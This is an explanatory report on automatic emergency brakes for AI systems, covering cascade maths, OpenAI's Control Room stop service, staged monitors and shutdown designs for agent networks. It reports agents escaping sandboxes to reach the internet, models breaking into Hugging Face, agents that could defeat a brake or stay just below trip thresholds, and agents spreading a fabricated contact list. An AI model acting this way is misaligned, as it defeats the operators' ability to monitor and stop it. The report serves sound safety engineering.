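# Automatic emergency brakes for AI systems: how they stop cascading failures and how they fail

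## What a cascading failure is and what an automatic brake must do

An automatic emergency brake detects a dangerous condition in a running system and stops, slows or isolates the activity without waiting for a person. Stock exchanges, power grids, chemical plants and cloud-computing services have long relied on such brakes. Researchers, companies and legislators now want them for AI too, especially for AI agents, which are AI models that use tools over many steps to do things such as run code or place orders. Agents can act on one another's output far faster than anyone can read it, so a mistake by one may reach hundreds of others before a person notices.

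The usual name for an automatic brake, "circuit breaker", comes from electrical engineering, where a breaker cuts the current when it exceeds what the wires can safely carry. After the stock market crash of October 1987, American exchanges borrowed the name for rules that halt trading when prices fall too far. Software engineers later gave it to code that stops sending requests to a failing service, a pattern that *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) credits to the engineers Michael Nygard and Martin Fowler. In AI research, "circuit breaker" also refers to an unrelated technique that interrupts harmful output inside a model.

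### How a failure spreads

In a cascading failure, each part that fails makes others fail, so the damage spreads by itself. In a motorway pile-up in fog, for example, one driver brakes too late and hits the car in front. The two wrecks block the lane, the next driver hits them, and the obstacle grows with each crash. The wrecks cause every collision after the first. Closing the road repairs none of the cars, but it ends the pile-up by stopping new cars from arriving.

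An automatic brake works in the same way, by cutting the links along which a failure travels. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the term "cascade event" for a feedback loop or spreading failure among many AI systems that moves too fast for human oversight, even though no system is pursuing a strategy. Gruetzemacher argues that a pre-positioned automatic brake suits such accidents because they end once the links are broken. For an AI system that works against its operators, Gruetzemacher instead wants deliberate measures that officials authorise step by step and keep in force until they have verified that the danger is over.

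Failures can also spread upward through a system. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, describe an AI system as a stack, with hardware at the bottom and agents at the top. They consider upward cascades more likely than downward ones because every layer depends on the ones beneath it. When one fault disables many supposedly independent parts at once, engineers call it a common-mode failure. For example, a bug in shared system software might disable a hundred agents. This can look like a very fast cascade from outside, but cutting the links between the agents would not stop it.

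### The parts of a brake

A brake needs a sensor, a trip rule, an action, a scope and a reset. In a chemical plant, the first three are separate pieces of equipment. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes sensors that measure a condition such as pressure, logic that compares the reading with a threshold, and valves that bring the plant to a safe state. A brake trips when it acts. A false trip occurs when there is no danger, and a missed trip is a failure to act when there is danger.

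*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a brake with all five parts for a walled-off market in which AI agents trade with one another. Its sensors would track signals such as a sudden rise in the number of transactions between agents, or one group of agents hoarding a resource. Crossing a threshold would trip the brake. The action could range from mild measures, such as higher transaction costs or a cap on how many requests an agent may send, to a full pause. The scope, meaning how much one trip stops, could be anything from a few fast-moving agents to all non-essential activity in the system. Full operation would resume only after the anomaly had been classified and, if necessary, contained.

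The sensor is easy to get wrong. Ordinary software usually returns an error code when it fails, and a brake can count those codes. *Compound AI System Reliability* reports that most failing AI components instead return a success code along with poor content. A brake that counted error codes would miss these failures, so its sensor has to measure the quality of the output. In fault-injection tests, which deliberately cause failures in a system, breakers that measured quality and tripped at five failures in 30 seconds cut the average cascade from 3.8 components to 0.4.

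Resetting the brake can also be dangerous, because restarting everything it stopped at once may cause a restart surge, an overload that can trip the brake again or break something new. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnostics and keeping them there until operators have verified that the original threat is gone.

A kill switch shuts a system down on command. It counts as an automatic brake only if a machine can give the command. The red button beside an escalator is a simple kill switch that a person must press. Perez describes a February 2026 accident in Somerville, Massachusetts, in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button before a transit employee stopped the machine. The man died ten days later. Nothing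 in Perez's account suggests that the button was faulty. An automatic brake doesn't have to wait for someone to press a button, but it also removes the chance for a sensible person to decide against stopping the system.

### Why seconds matter

Stopping time runs from the start of the danger to the end of the activity, and includes detection, decision and execution. Suppose the number of affected parts doubles every 60 seconds. After *t* seconds, the damage is 2 to the power *t*/60 times what it was at the start. A stop after 35 seconds leaves about 1.5 times the initial damage. A person who has to read an alert, find the right screen and confirm that the problem is real might reasonably take 15 minutes to stop the system. By then the damage has doubled fifteen times, to 32,768 times its initial level.

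Real systems have a limited number of parts, so a cascade can't keep doubling. In a network of a thousand agents, a cascade that starts with one agent and doubles every minute reaches all of them in about ten minutes, so a person who acts at minute fifteen is too late to save any. Whether 35 seconds is fast depends on how quickly the damage grows. If it doubled every 10 seconds, a 35-second stop would leave about eleven times the initial damage.

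This suggests a second remedy, slowing the system down. Perez points out that physics sets the time a train needs to stop, and no rule can shorten it, but a speed limit can keep the stop adequate for the hazard. Similarly, if a cap on how often agents may call one another stretched the doubling time from one minute to two, the 15-minute stop would leave 181 times the initial damage instead of 32,768. The cap would do this without having to detect the failure, but it would also slow the agents when nothing is wrong.

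### Why most trips are false

Because cascades move fast, designers are pushed towards a sensitive brake that trips on the first faint sign, but a more sensitive brake also gives more false alarms. Suppose a brake checks the system a million times a day and gives a false alarm once in every 100,000 checks. It will trip falsely ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year. If a real cascade comes once a year and the brake never misses it, about one trip in 3,651 is genuine.

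The argument comes from computer security. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes a hypothetical small office network that produces a million log records a day, grouped into 100,000 events, and suffers two intrusions a day. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be. At the lower false-alarm rate, raising detection from 70 to 100 per cent increases the share of real alarms only from 58 to 66 per cent. The false-alarm rate matters more because harmless events vastly outnumber intrusions. A cascade that happens once a year is 730 times rarer than the intrusions in this example.

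Drawing on studies of plant control rooms, Axelsson thought that most operators would lose all trust in an alarm that was wrong half the time. An automatic brake can trip whether or not operators trust it, but only if they leave it switched on, and ten needless stops a day are a strong reason to disconnect it.

In the example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1 in 365 million for half the trips to be genuine. One way to achieve this is to trip the brake only when two sensors agree. If each gives a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, and their errors are independent, both will err together once in ten billion checks, or about once in 27 years. But their errors may not be independent. Two sensors that read the same data feed will both be wrong whenever the feed is, which is another case of common-mode failure. The brake will also miss any cascade that either sensor misses. Another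 way to reduce false alarms is to wait and see whether the signal persists, but in a system that doubles every minute, waiting a minute doubles the damage.

### When to stop

Are 3,650 false trips a year too many? That depends on what they cost. Let *p* be the probability that a cascade has begun, *C* the cost of a needless stop, and *L* the loss that a stop averts if the cascade is real. Carrying on costs *pL* on average. Stopping costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, because the stop is needless only when there is no cascade. Stopping is the cheaper choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

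*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a needless stop costs $10,000 and a stopped cascade saves $990,000, the threshold is a 1 per cent chance of a cascade. A brake that follows the rule will correctly trip even when the stop is 98 per cent likely to be needless. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, makes the same point with a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. In the yearly example, where one trip in 3,651 is genuine, stopping every time is worthwhile if a cascade would cost more than 3,650 needless stops. That could easily be true for a brake that pauses one agent for a second, but it almost certainly isn't for one that halts a whole company's computing, which is a reason to keep the scope of a sensitive brake small.

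*Predictability and economic value* traces the weather forecaster's version of this rule to 1922. A medical version states when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same formula as the rule above, with *B* in place of *L* and *H* in place of *C*. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, treat the fable as a problem of this kind. Their villagers lose *C* each time they run up the hill, whether or not there is a wolf, so the threshold is *C*/*L*. The formulas differ only because *L* in the rule above already has *C* subtracted from it.

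The formula depends on several assumptions. Someone must estimate *p*, because a raw sensor reading is not a probability. *Predictability and economic value* acknowledges two further limits, that the consequences must fit on a single numerical scale and that the operator must care only about the long-run average. An operator whom one cascade would ruin should stop sooner than the formula indicates. Djulbegovic and colleagues stress that the medical model also requires the size of the loss not to depend on the probability. In a cascade the two are linked, because the evidence grows stronger as the damage spreads, and by the time *p* is high there may be less left to save.

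Above all, the rule assumes that stopping is itself safe, and often it isn't. Perez notes that an emergency stop can throw riders down an escalator, and that an abrupt halt in a chemical plant can cause the release that the operators feared, which is why plants shut down in a fixed sequence. Suppose that every stop, needless or not, does additional harm *S*. The threshold then rises to (*C* + *S*)/(*C* + *L*). In the earlier example, an *S* of $490,000 would raise it from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, and if *S* were as large as *L*, stopping would never be worthwhile. Halting an AI agent can also leave work half-finished, since, as Perez observes, the tasks it has already scheduled and the instructions it has already sent remain. For similar reasons, Gruetzemacher would generally not let automatic systems take the most drastic measures, such as shutting down power supplies, because a false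 trip would do too much harm. He makes an exception for extreme cases in which people have lost the ability to act.

### When the brake itself breaks

A brake can itself break, so its designer has to choose in advance what happens then. A brake that fails closed blocks activity, while one that fails open lets it continue.

Gruetzemacher argues that the brake should fail closed, meaning that the default should be disconnection if something compromises it. Chemical plants commonly work this way, with valves that move to a safe position when they lose power or signal. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists "failing open" there because a product that drops to a less secure state after an error becomes easier to attack.

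AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, does the opposite in Route 53, a service that directs users to working servers. Route 53 sends regular test requests, called health checks, and stops directing users to any server that fails them. Suppose one of three servers fails under heavy load. The other two take on its traffic, and if that overwhelms them, they fail too. The safety mechanism has then contributed to the cascade by removing servers. Once all three have failed, Route 53 sends traffic to all of them again. It does the same whenever every server fails its checks, because a server may fail a badly configured check and still be able to serve users. According to AWS's *Health checks for your target groups*, the company's load balancers, which spread requests over many servers, also fail open when all the servers look unhealthy at once.

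Both policies make sense where they are used, and the trip rule shows why. A broken brake gives no evidence, so *p* falls back to the ordinary rate of cascades. With one cascade a year and an hour to repair the brake, the chance of a cascade during the repair is about 1 in 8,760. Failing closed is then worthwhile only if a cascade would do more than roughly 8,760 times as much harm as an hour's stoppage. That is probably not true of a web shop, but it might be true of a reactor vessel. The calculation changes if the danger can break the brake. A burglar cuts the alarm wire first, so a dead alarm is a reason to suspect a burglar. Perez remarks that a train resists stopping only through its momentum, whereas a sufficiently capable AI agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat that mechanism. Where agents can reach the brake, its failure is evidence that a cascade may be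 under way, so *p* is higher than 1 in 8,760.

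## OpenAI's Control Room: stopping research models within 35 seconds

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, an automatic brake for the models it is still training and testing. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the system itself goes down. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice that something is wrong, which was twelve minutes in an incident at OpenAI seven weeks earlier.

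### How a stop works

Running a trained model is called inference, and the software that does it is an inference engine. An AI agent needs the engine at every step. The program around the model sends the engine a request that describes the task so far, and the engine runs the model and returns the next action, such as a command to search some files. The program carries out the action and sends a new request with the result. If the engine stops responding, the agent can't choose another action.

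凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room interrupts this loop. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. When they find a possible problem, they raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To pause it, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests inference, the engine checks whether the job still has permission to run and refuses the request if Control Room has marked it as terminated.

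Control Room is an automatic brake as well as a kill switch because a monitor can trigger a stop. A monitor that detects that a model has reached the live internet automatically notifies the security team and pauses the job, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026). When a monitor only raises an alert, staff decide whether to stop the job. Each stop order applies to one job, so its scope is fairly small, though a single training job can run many copies of a model at once.

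The inference engines enforce the stop, so research teams don't have to build a shutdown routine into every job. This is probably the design's best feature, because a routine inside a job works only if someone remembered to write it and the job's code is working properly. A job that needs stopping may well have faulty code.

Refusing inference doesn't necessarily stop programs the agent has already started, which is the problem Perez raised about scheduled tasks. OpenAI also runs research jobs in sandboxes, closed environments that restrict the files, tools and network connections a model can use. These should limit what a leftover program can reach. Control Room can't stop a model that runs on another company's engines, because those engines never check with it.

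### Where the 35 seconds come from

The delay comes from a cache, where an engine briefly stores Control Room's answers about whether a job may run. The engine reuses these answers because checking with Control Room before every request would slow down each request and flood the central service with queries. If Control Room marks a job as terminated just after an engine has stored a "yes", the job can continue until the stored answer expires.

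Thirty-five seconds is therefore the longest delay, and many stops should be quicker. If stored answers lasted the full 35 seconds and stop orders arrived at random moments, the average delay would be about 17.5 seconds. A training job running 1,000 copies of a model, each issuing a command every five seconds, could still issue 7,000 commands in 35 seconds.

凤凰网 reports that OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay and eventually make the stop immediate. Stored answers could expire sooner, but halving their lifetime would double the number of checks and make the engines more likely to run out of valid answers if the central service dropped out for a few seconds. Control Room could instead send each stop order straight to the engines without waiting for them to check. A lost order would then cause a missed trip, unless the engines also kept checking.

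The timing starts at slightly different moments in the two accounts. OpenAI counts from the decision to intervene, and 凤凰网 counts from when Control Room receives the order. These moments are nearly the same when a monitor gives the order. The gap could be larger when a person does, because they must still find the right job and send the order after deciding to stop it.

### Which jobs it covers

Control Room connects "every research inference workload", in OpenAI's words, including agents that act during training and evaluation and jobs that use a model to process data. The fail-closed protection is narrower. It covers all research on frontier models, the company's most capable, and 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI is extending it to other research. For now, an outage of Control Room would block frontier research but might leave some other jobs running without a working brake.

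The system doesn't cover ChatGPT or OpenAI's other public products, so the 35-second figure doesn't apply to them. OpenAI says these products run on a more centralised architecture and that it already has ways to withdraw a public model and respond to emergencies.

### The incident of 20 September

OpenAI's research brakes had failed in September, seven weeks before the announcement. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, draws on the company's incident report. On 20 September an agent in a training sandbox reached the public internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The alert, the acknowledgement and the shutdown came at these times:

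| Minutes after the first successful query | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent reaches the outside chatbot |
| About 12 | A monitor raises an alert |
| About 15 | A staff member acknowledges the alert |
| About 162 | Staff end the training run by hand |

OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. This was a missed trip, in this report's terms, but the sensor didn't cause it. The monitor detected the problem and a person responded within three minutes, yet the agent kept running for almost two and a half hours after someone at OpenAI knew about the alert.

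The company then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after a safety investigation and improvements to its defences, but said it would not resume training the model involved.

Control Room addresses the longest of these delays. If a monitor had been able to send a working stop order as soon as it raised the alert, the agent would have stopped at most 12 minutes and 35 seconds after its first successful query, instead of after about 162 minutes. If the order had waited for the staff member's acknowledgement, the agent would have stopped within about 15 minutes and 35 seconds.

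But detection would then take up about 95 per cent of the stopping time. Removing the cache would save 35 seconds, while detecting twice as fast would save six minutes. The September incident involved a single agent and was not a cascade. In the thousand-agent network described earlier, where the number of affected agents doubled every minute, a failure would have reached every agent before the alert.

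### How the monitors work

OpenAI had already rebuilt its monitoring that summer. Stan reports that in July 2026, several of the company's models evaded their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Until then, OpenAI had mainly monitored frontier training and its own staff's use of frontier models, but not every job in which a model used tools.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the replacement. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the whole sequence of the model's actions and any available reasoning. The investigators look for problems such as unauthorised access, data theft and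 attempts to defeat safeguards.

The stages reduce the number of false alarms, a problem discussed in the previous section. Suppose a job produces a billion tokens a day and the first detector gives a false alarm once in a million tokens, or 1,000 times a day. If the investigators dismiss all but one in 1,000 of these, one false alarm a day remains, which people can handle. However, the investigators check only what the first detector flags, so a problem it misses never reaches them. A stop works only if the monitor detects the problem, and models have become harder to monitor.

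OpenAI requires this monitoring when a model at least as capable as one called Sol uses tools in any evaluation or in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards for good results. On 7 August, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools, because Astra is more capable and OpenAI thought it might be dangerously good at hacking.

### The 30-minute rule

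The August document also says that when the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The teams don't need to show that the danger is real or even likely. This fits the trip rule in the previous section, under which a small chance of a large loss can justify a stop. It also guards against a common delay in emergencies, when people keep investigating because the evidence is still unclear.

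The rule still allows a slow response, however. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors surface concerning activity, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to decide, so an agent could run for an hour after the first sign of trouble without anyone missing a target. The rule also depends on the stop working once someone orders it. If the September alert fell under the rule, a pause was due about 42 minutes after the agent's first successful query. The run ended about two hours after that.

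Automatic pausing stops the job before people work out whether the alarm was real, instead of after. OpenAI had tried this on a smaller scale with a monitor for long-running agent sessions. OpenAI says the monitor follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. Pausing first suits a job that can pick up where it left off, because a false alarm then only delays it.

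The choice between a pause and an alert depends mostly on how much harm an agent could do in half an hour. An agent that has already reached the live internet could plausibly do a great deal, so waiting for a team to finish its inquiry is hard to defend. When a model's reasoning contains an ambiguous line but its sandbox appears intact, it makes more sense to ask a person first. OpenAI divides pauses from alerts in roughly this way.

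### What monitoring and false alarms cost

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference it monitors, although the proportion varies a lot between jobs. The monitoring uses this computing power even when nothing goes wrong.

False alarms might well cost less than monitoring. If a training run uses 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each, pausing it for 30 minutes while staff investigate a false alarm wastes $15,000. One such pause a day would take up about 2 per cent of the run's time, so nearly ten a day would match the cost of monitoring, assuming that inference makes up most of the run's computing. If a timely stop would save $15 million in a real emergency, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real emergency is above about 1 in 1,000.

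These figures are illustrative and assume the run can resume cleanly. A false alarm that forced researchers to discard a week of training would cost 336 times as much as a half-hour pause. False alarms also have effects that are hard to put in dollars. A team whose run keeps stopping for no good reason will want a less sensitive monitor and may get one.

During a longer stop, the chips can be used for other work. On 7 August OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments, and a significant number of Astra jobs had to wait. In the following week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. The stop therefore delayed one line of research but wasted relatively little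 hardware.

This is encouraging for a brake that stops only a few jobs. If Control Room pauses one job for a day, another can probably use the chips. Reassigning chips helps less during a half-hour pause, which may end before anyone has done it, and less still when every frontier job stops at once.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, also argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

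If OpenAI applied the principle strictly, it would have to stop any run without an adequate case, even if no monitor had raised an alarm. That would cover some dangers that Control Room can't, such as a gap in the monitoring that staff had found but not yet fixed. But it would work over days or weeks, so it couldn't replace a brake that works in seconds.

### When Control Room itself breaks

If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engines reject all requests from jobs under its fail-closed protection until the service is working again. A failure in this one service can halt all of OpenAI's frontier research. Even if Control Room worked 99.9 per cent of the time, a respectable figure for an ordinary web service, its outages would stop that research for almost nine hours a year.

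Whether failing closed is worth its drawbacks depends on whether the models being controlled could disable Control Room, and they plausibly could. OpenAI is training models that it believes may be exceptionally good at hacking, and some of its models have already got around their controls. Failing closed also removes an obvious motive for an attack, because an agent that disabled Control Room would lose its own access to the engines.

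The design gives less protection if Control Room keeps running but gives wrong answers. If an attacker made it treat a terminated job as permitted, or a bug lost a stop order, the engines would have no outage to react to. To catch such faults, a separate system has to check that terminated jobs have actually stopped.

Failing closed also makes Control Room a target for someone who wants to disrupt OpenAI's research rather than free a model, because they would only need to break this one service. An operator can reduce the risk by running several copies in different places, but a shared fault could still disable them all. OpenAI says it built Control Room to keep working when other systems fail, which should at least prevent a fault elsewhere from setting off a company-wide stop.

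During a long outage, staff would also be under pressure to bypass the brake. A bypass might be necessary, for instance to run the models OpenAI uses for its own security work. But any bypass lets somebody override a brake that fails closed, and people are most likely to use it when they least understand the situation.

Releasing a brake can also do damage. On 4 March 2026, it caused an outage involving a different OpenAI system, which assigns computing power to the company's public models. According to OpenAI's write-up, a protective circuit breaker had paused some of the scheduling, but other automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the breaker released, all the queued changes ran at once and took many inference engines out of service. Customers saw errors and delays for about 30 minutes, until engineers had reassigned the machines by hand.

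The breaker worked as designed, but the systems around it kept running as usual, which caused the problem. Afterwards OpenAI said it would prevent queued actions from running in large batches after a long pause and make the state of its breakers easier to see. An outage of Control Room could leave a similar backlog, with every frontier job waiting to request inference, so the recovery needs as much planning as the stop to avoid a surge at restart. OpenAI restarted more gradually after the Hugging Face breach, reviewing each paused job to decide whether it could safely resume.

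### Testing the brake

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes containing models in sandboxes as the main measure for the research stage. According to 凤凰网's account of the document, OpenAI continuously tests this containment by having its strongest models try to reach the real internet, break out of their sandboxes and contact other isolated agents. OpenAI accepts that even several layers of isolation might not contain a more capable model.

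These attacks test whether a model can get out, but testing whether Control Room would then stop it takes a drill. The simplest drill is to send a stop order for a real job and time how long the engines keep responding. A better one would stage a harmless breach without alerting the monitors or staff in advance, and start timing at the breach. In September, the monitor worked and the staff member responded, but the automatic stop that should have followed didn't happen, a fault that testing the monitor alone would not have found.

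One successful drill is weak evidence that a brake is reliable, because a brake that fails once in 100 attempts will still pass a single test 99 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, a tester needs about 300 successful stops in a row, since a brake with that failure rate would pass 300 tests only about 5 per cent of the time. OpenAI runs enough research jobs that 300 drills should be practical, particularly on small jobs that can resume afterwards. However, the calculation assumes that the drills resemble the emergency. Stopping 300 cooperative jobs would be much weaker evidence that the brake could stop a job whose agent was trying to keep running.

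## Circuit breakers proposed for networks of AI agents

Control Room stops one job at a time, and it works because OpenAI owns the engines that the job's agents depend on. Many agents now work in networks, dividing up a task and passing results to one another. A brake for a network must also deal with work that a faulty agent has already passed on. Researchers have proposed several designs since 2025, but much of the evidence for them comes from simulations and recorded runs.

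### How a mistake travels between agents

Agents often pass work to each other as ordinary text, and the receiving agent tends to treat it as correct. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) identify three conditions that let an error pass from agent to agent unnoticed. Free text gives an agent many ways to express a wrong answer that looks right. Agents built on the same model share its blind spots. And often no agent compares the finished work with the user's original request.

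Their best example comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look the list up. Sonnet found nothing and created an empty file with a convincing name. Every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist, and each wasted more than eight hours before a person intervened. The agents ran on models from different companies, so using different models wasn't enough to prevent the error from spreading.

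Agents can also make a failure worse by retrying. If three agents in a chain each make three attempts at a failing request, the service at the end of the chain receives 27 requests instead of one. If the service was failing because it was overloaded, the retries will keep it overloaded.

A different problem arises when an agent starts sub-agents and delegates work to them. If someone shuts down this coordinating agent, the sub-agents may keep working unsupervised. An operator who sees that the coordinator has stopped could easily conclude that the danger is over.

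### Measuring the spread

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false statement in each of six widely used frameworks for running groups of agents. The statement was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, and they put it in the instructions of the first agent to act. They counted an agent as misled if it repeated the claim or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent was eventually misled, even in some groups that included a reviewer or quality checker.

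In frameworks where agents broadcast their messages to one another, this took at most about three message steps. A brake that waited a few steps to see whether the signal persisted would trip too late.

Two of the frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, route work through a supervisor. The false claim reached every agent in both when it started with the supervisor, but only 15.9 per cent of agents in CrewAI and 9.7 per cent in LangGraph when it started with an ordinary worker. The supervisor is therefore the best place for a sensitive detector, but a false trip there would also interrupt the most work.

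Xie and colleagues model the process much as one would model an epidemic. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim passes it to each agent that reads its output with probability β. An agent that has adopted the claim drops it again with probability δ. If *k* of the agents it reads have adopted the claim, an unaffected agent adopts it with probability 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ. For networks without a central agent, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, so three affected neighbours give a 75 per cent chance of adoption in a single round. While few agents are affected, the error grows if:

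βρ > δ

Here ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which agents read which, and it rises as the connections become denser. If six agents all read one another, ρ is 5 and βρ is 1.85, which is 74 times δ. A brake that filters messages would have to stop nearly 99 per cent of transmissions to make the error die out. Meeting the criterion still doesn't guarantee that an error stays contained, because in a chain where messages run only one way, ρ is zero but an error can pass from the first agent to the last.

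Passing work between agents can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tracked false and unsupported claims through chains of three agents. Their score for such claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, although answer quality also fell slightly with each handover.

The agents' tasks probably explain the difference. The later agents in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains were refining an answer, so they had reason to question it, whereas Xie and colleagues' agents received the planted notice as background to some other task. If this explanation is right, a brake that tripped at every error would often interrupt agents that were about to correct it.

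### A brake with several levels

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes the five-part brake described in the first section, which borrows from the trading halts on stock exchanges. The brake's sensors would track bursts of transactions, the hoarding of resources, and how quickly the network produces new tools. A tool that one agent writes can give many others a new ability, so a sudden rise in new tools could mean that the network is becoming more capable faster than anyone can test it.

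The mildest responses, raising transaction costs and limiting requests, could apply to just one part of the market. If an agent began creating new agents unusually fast, for example, the system could quarantine agents and restrict their resources without a full pause. In an emergency, it could disable a whole class of tools, such as those that let agents modify themselves.

Higher prices are probably the weakest of these measures against a runaway failure. A trader who pays more per transaction may decide to trade less, but an agent stuck in a loop may not respond to the price at all and stop only when its money runs out. An agent with $10 that sends 50 requests a second at a tenth of a cent each can continue for 200 seconds. A tenfold price rise cuts this to 20 seconds, but it would have little effect on an agent with a large budget. A rate limit works even if the agent doesn't respond to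 price.

Agents might also learn to stay just below the thresholds. If the limit is 100 transactions a minute for each agent, fifty agents making 99 each can carry out 4,950 a minute without tripping a breaker. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore recommends hidden thresholds that change over time. These would be harder to evade, but honest firms would also find it harder to avoid false trips because they couldn't know how close they were to the limit. A limit on the combined activity of related agents could be public and still stop the fifty agents, provided the system could identify which agents were related.

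After a halt, the network could not resume full operation until the anomaly had been analyzed, and the proposal sets no deadline for this. A false trip would therefore last until the analysis showed it was false, which could take hours in a large network. Operators would also have to decide in advance which activity is essential enough to continue during a full pause. The researchers acknowledge that many of their proposed measures need further development before anyone can use them.

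### Stopping the sub-agents too

Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown for sub-agents that keep running after their coordinator stops. A coordinator that receives a stop order passes it to its sub-agents, which must pass it to any agents they have started. *Distributional AGI Safety* adds that the system must keep track of every process an agent has started or delegated, because a stop order can't reach an unrecorded process.

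Recursive shutdown can fail because it relies on a coordinator, which may crash without sending the order or may itself be faulty and the reason for the stop. Reid and colleagues therefore also suggest giving each agent a limited lifespan, after which it shuts down without needing a message. If agents have a ten-minute limit and lose their coordinator at a random moment, they will keep running for five minutes on average, which is slow for a brake.

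Limited lifespans don't help if agents can replace themselves. If each agent starts two new ones before it expires, the number of agents doubles with each generation, and one agent has 1,024 descendants in the tenth. Reid and colleagues' remaining control, a cap on the number of sub-agents and the resources they use, would stop this growth. A shared expiry time, which sub-agents inherit from their coordinator and can't extend, would also work.

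These three controls are simple and cheap, and a firm that lets its agents start other agents has little excuse for leaving them out. Reid and colleagues recommend the controls but do not report a trial of them, so a firm would have to measure for itself how many agents are still running a minute after a stop order.

### Six blocked agents for one failure

Stopping everything downstream of a fault is harder to justify. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) simulates a financial firm with 17 agents and 15 links between them. Each link means one agent uses another's output. Every agent must pass a test before it may run. If one fails, the paper's rule blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through others, and leaves the rest running.

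In the simulation, Narayanan and Nagaraj make the agent that manages trades fail its test. The rule then blocks six others:

| Blocked agent's job | Links from the failed agent |
|---|---|
| Monitoring position limits | 1 |
| Calculating exposure to trading partners | 1 |
| Warning when a limit is breached | 2 |
| Retrieving internal data | 2 |
| Looking up reference data | 2 |
| Formatting reports | 3 |

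The other ten agents keep running. Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that the rule always blocks exactly the agents downstream of a failure, so if the map of links is complete, a fault can't reach any agent that is still running.

The simulation can't show how many of the six blocked agents would have done harm. All six had passed their own tests. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated a harmful change in behaviour, but only in the seven agents that had failed or been blocked. Their detector flagged all seven, which is some evidence about the detector but doesn't show whether the six needed blocking.

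A rough estimate is still possible. Suppose each link passes on the fault with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two of the blocked agents are one link from the failure, three are two links away and one is three links away, so the expected number of harmful agents is:

2*q* + 3*q*² + *q*³

If *q* is 0.9, about five of the six would have done harm, and the rule looks sensible. If *q* is 0.5, fewer than two would have, and if *q* is 0.1, the expected number is 0.23. Measurements of real agents don't establish which value is realistic, since Xie and colleagues found errors that spread almost everywhere and Jamshidi and colleagues found errors that faded.

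Blocking is also harder to justify for agents farther from the failure. At *q* = 0.5, the chance of harm is one in two for an agent next to the failure but one in eight for the agent that formats reports. By the trip rule in the first section, blocking an adjacent agent is worthwhile if the loss prevented exceeds the loss from a needless stop. For the report formatter, the loss prevented would have to be more than seven times the loss from a needless stop. It would make more sense to block the nearest agents at once and quickly retest the others. Narayanan and Nagaraj label blocked agents by whether they are next to the failure, so that staff know where to look first, but they block both groups.

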